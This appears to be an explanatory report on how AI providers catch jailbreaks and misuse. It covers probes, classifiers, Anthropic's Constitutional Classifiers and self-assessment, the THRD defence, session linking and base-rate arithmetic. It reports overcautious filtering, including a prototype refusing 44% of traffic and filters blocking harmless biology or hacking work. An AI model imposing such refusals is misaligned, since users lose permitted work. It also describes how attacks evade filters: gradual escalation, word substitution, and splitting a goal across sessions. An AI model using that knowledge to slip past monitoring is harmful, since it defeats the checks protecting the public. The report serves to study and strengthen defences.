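While the model processes the text, a probe can check its activations. A probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

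**probability of harm = σ(w·a + b)**

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of the probe's weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The main model calculates the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion.

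A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on. It may also miss gradual attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a Crescendo conversation moved the activations for a harmful reply closer to those for harmless replies.

An output filter checks the reply itself, so it can catch harmful content however the user obtained it. Chat products display a reply as the model writes it, so the filter has to classify unfinished text and can't take back what the user has already seen. It can also miss a reply that makes sense only alongside the request, such as when the user has told the model to replace certain words with innocent ones.

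A filter that reads the request and reply together can often recognise such a substitution. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation immediately after responding. The software adds a short instruction, and Claude notes whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little computation because the key-value cache already holds the conversation.

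At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it marked high priority. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. But self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

The obvious objection to self-assessment is that the model is checking its own work. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* that a jailbreak that persuaded the model to answer may still influence its review of that answer. He expects companies to combine self-assessment with independent controls. Yong and Bach found that models could still recognise harm in requests they complied with, which is mildly encouraging, but those models had lost their refusals through training, not through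 a jailbreak in the context.

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations. Anthropic uses automated classifiers and human reviewers, and can disable a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some run by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors. Monitoring can uncover a campaign that isn't apparent from any single message, but often only after the user has received some harmful answers.

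### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its own filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained an input filter and an output filter from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category, and the researchers then used translation, paraphrase and known jailbreaks to create more varied examples. Listing permitted content taught the filters not to block everything related to a dangerous subject.

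After every token, the output filter estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filtering system that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent between 3,242 and 7,417 hours on it. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, and none answered more than five with similar detail to that model.

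The model alone gave harmful answers to 14% of a sample of the attackers' prompts. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%. A software error made one reported attack appear to succeed on every question, because it let up to 128 more tokens through after the output filter had flagged a response.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues then built smaller filters for chemical weapons only, with a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests, these cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%. They raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

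These results support the method, but the strongest human test, thousands of hours of attacks, was run on the strict prototype. The practical version, which had the low refusal rate, faced only automated attacks.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the older pair of filters by splitting up a request or disguising the reply. These methods also made the model less capable, an effect called the jailbreak tax. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers still considered the weakness serious because a better attack might preserve more of the model's ability.

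An exchange classifier replaced the input filter. It first reads the request alone, then checks the reply against the request as the model writes. This was more robust but used 50% more compute than the older pair of input and output filters. To save compute, a smaller classifier then screened exchanges first and sent only suspicious ones to the larger classifier. Many false alarms were acceptable at this stage because the smaller classifier didn't block exchanges itself.

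The final version uses a probe for the first stage. Training a probe is difficult because each label describes a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. If the same opening leads to harm in half of the examples, ordinary training pushes the probe's estimate towards 50% during that opening. Cunningham and colleagues gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored highest, so it could give the opening a low score and raise its estimate later. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token would not trigger an alarm.

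The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they do better together than either does alone.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

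| System | Computing cost, older pair = 100 | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system used about a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier. The three newer systems together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older pair's rate. But their individual counts of 2, 5 and 1 are too small to show which is the most robust.

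Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, though one may still exist. Nobody in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got the two-classifier system to answer every question, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own version of the older filters had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Much of the apparent improvement must therefore come from differences between the tests or other changes to the filters.

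### System cards and government tests

Filters are harder to tune for subjects where harmful and ordinary work overlap. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5's filters blocked about 85% fewer biology requests after Anthropic changed them in August 2026. The filters still covered fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

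In the system card for Fable 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The model's hacking filters raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still block some harmless work and trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic chose this wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

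The UK's AI Security Institute has tested filters from several companies. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the institute's testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The time also varied by subject, from 5 hours for biological misuse to 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance, so Davies credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards.

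The hours needed to break a defence are an uncertain measure of its strength, because they also depend on the testers' skill and tools. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A defence that took experts hours to break may take less time with such a tool.

The institute also tested the launch version of Fable 5. SC Media reports that within a few hours, the institute's testers found a jailbreak for single requests about software vulnerabilities. After about two days, they had extended it to harmful tasks with several steps, though they did not complete a long task in full. The institute warned against comparing these times with its other results, because it had limited time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

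### How much a filter needs to read

How much a filter reads, whether one turn, one session or several linked sessions, limits which attacks it can recognise. A filter that reads one turn can miss an escalating conversation because the last message may be an innocent-looking request to continue or expand. The request's meaning depends on earlier turns, which the model can read but the filter can't. Making the filter more accurate on single messages doesn't help if the message contains no sign of the attacker's aim.

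Even a filter that reads a whole session can miss session splitting, because no single session contains the whole goal. To recognise that goal, the provider has to know which sessions belong together and compare them. Li and colleagues note that branching attacks, which use several related conversations, pose a similar problem. A monitor that examines those conversations separately can miss the attack, even if all of them are on file.

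A filter that assesses the whole conversation can still act before it ends. Li and colleagues suggest updating a risk estimate after each turn and intervening once the evidence passes a threshold. They recommend testing how early such a monitor reacts and how stable its decisions are, as well as whether it eventually detects the attack.

### When more context makes detection worse

Reading more of a conversation helps a filter only if it can use the additional text. Sheta and Masoudi (2026) tested this in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* with GradSafe, a detector designed for single messages. GradSafe calculates how training the model to agree to a request would change its weights, without actually changing them. It then measures how closely the direction of that change matches the usual direction for harmful requests.

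The researchers scored groups of consecutive user messages and gave each conversation the highest score among its groups. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen attack would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

Using groups of three messages, the detector scored 0.98 at telling 537 human-written attacks from harmless conversations written by a language model, but only 0.76 at telling them from 2,000 real conversations. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak text, so not every flag was a mistake, but the filter flagged too many conversations to be useful at that threshold.

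The detector did worse with more context, scoring 0.81 on Llama 3.1 8B when it read one message at a time and 0.74 when it read all the user's messages together. The researchers think the harmless text diluted the signal from the harmful part. Even the single-message version caught only about half of the attacks when allowed to flag 10% of the real conversations.

Gradual attacks were even harder to detect. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the detector scored 0.50 with single messages. With groups of three it scored 0.31, which means it usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary chats. On a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, it scored only 0.55 to 0.59 even on the human-written attacks, and reading all the messages together worked best.

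These results don't show that filters should ignore the conversation history. The detector processed only the user's messages, but in a Crescendo attack the harmful content usually appears in the model's replies. It also gave each block of text a single score that didn't reflect how the conversation had developed.

### A defence that tracks risk over a conversation

THRD, a defence that requires no training, uses the history in a more structured way. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, have a language model make three kinds of judgement. It rates the risk of the current message from 1 to 5, decides whether the conversation so far is heading towards harm, and, when certain conditions suggest a risk, decides whether the last reply might help someone cause harm. A formula combines them:

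**risk = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H**

R is the rating of the current message, and H combines the warnings from the previous turn's checks of the history and the reply. If there were no warnings, H is zero. If R is 3 and H is 2, the risk is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. THRD answers normally up to a risk of 2, answers cautiously up to 3.5 and refuses above that, so the earlier warnings turn a cautious answer into a refusal. When R is 5, the message is risky enough on its own for THRD to refuse, and the history has no effect.

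THRD also adds a penalty if the risk has not fallen over three consecutive turns. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in that session.

The THRD defence reduced the success rate of two automated attacks on two small open-weight models from 73–100% to 0.2–4.0%. It caught only 18% of attacks on Qwen and 29% on Llama at the first message, which supports reading the whole session. In one test on Llama, removing the history check raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 26.1%.

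The order of the earlier turns mattered much less, so most of the useful evidence was apparently in the content of the messages. When the researchers shuffled the history before the check, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time instead of 0.7% on Qwen, and 1.2% instead of 0.8% on Llama.

This protection adds about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 seconds on Llama with a single consumer graphics card. It also raised refusals of harmless requests on XSTest from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama. XSTest contains single requests, so these figures don't measure the effect of refusing the rest of a session after one false alarm. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations would set one off and be refused from that turn on.

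The attackers did not design their methods to defeat THRD. Ma, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks could target it specifically or spread the harmful aim over longer conversations.

### The privacy cost of linked records

A filter can check a single session and then discard the text. To connect sessions, a provider has to keep records and know which ones belong to the same person or group. Those records can reveal much more about a user than one conversation can, including their health, work and politics. Hackers could also steal the records, or a government could demand them.

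Some providers make data retention a condition of access. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers had to accept 30 days of it to use Fable 5. That is a serious obstacle for an organisation that has promised its own clients not to let anyone else store their data.

In November 2026, Anthropic began a public test of a system for customers that don't let the company keep their conversations. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversation data stays in the customer's own cloud storage, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). This limits who holds the conversations, but they still have to be stored.

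Clio, an older Anthropic tool, works with anonymised data. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) describes how it extracts features such as the topic and number of turns from each conversation, then groups similar conversations for analysts to examine. This can reveal many people doing the same suspicious thing. It seems less suited to finding a goal that one person has split across conversations, because the parts may be about different topics and end up in different groups.

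Linking sessions also has practical limits. An attacker can use several accounts or several companies' models, and no provider sees all of those conversations. More aggressive linking could catch some of these attackers, but it would also link the sessions of more innocent people, such as colleagues who share an office network.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful conversations are rare, so most of the conversations that even an accurate filter flags can be harmless. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct.

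In general, the share of flags that are right is

**d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))**

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate, and *b* is the base rate, the share of all conversations that are harmful. If 1% of conversations were harmful instead of 0.01%, about 91% of the conversations the same filter flagged would be harmful. A filter can therefore look excellent in a test where half of the conversations are attacks and still produce mostly false alarms in everyday use.

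Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more than improving detection from 95% to 100%, which would add only five correct flags in the original example. At a rate of 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of the flags would be right. At 1%, the rate in Anthropic's self-assessment test, there would be about 10,000, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be right. A check with that rate is better suited to choosing conversations for further review than to blocking them automatically.

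A second check can make the flags much more reliable. If it keeps 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 90 correct flags and 10 false ones remain, so 90% are right. This assumes the two checks' errors are independent. If both flag the same harmless chemistry questions, the second removes fewer false flags, which is one reason to combine a probe with a separate classifier.

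### What a provider can do after a flag

The simplest response to a jailbroken session is to end it, so the user has to start again with a new history. THRD's rule of refusing everything after the first refusal has a similar effect. Removing this rule raised the attack success rate in one test from 1.6% to 5.2%, because some attackers recovered after a refusal. However, the user can still open a new session and use what they learned to try again.

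Clearing the context removes the jailbreak text and lets the user continue. It also removes the harmless parts of the conversation, which could mean losing hours of work with a coding agent. The provider could delete only the suspicious messages, but those messages may have influenced later replies that remain in the context. The provider must deal with notes in persistent memory separately.

A provider can also pass the request to a weaker model. When Fable 5's filters detect hacking, the product switches to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm is less disruptive than it would be if the filter blocked the request. The protection depends on the weaker model being unable or unwilling to give much dangerous help. If the software also passes on the full conversation history,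 any jailbreak in it may work on the second model too.

Suspending an account blocks every session the user might open with it. This makes sense when someone has repeatedly tried to cause serious harm, since ending one conversation would barely slow them down. They may still return under another name, and a mistaken suspension can keep an innocent customer from doing work that depends on the model.

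The right response therefore depends on how reliable the evidence is. In the example with 95 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, automatic suspension would punish more than ten innocent users for every guilty one. Switching all the flagged users to a weaker model would do much less damage and give human reviewers time to decide which accounts to suspend.
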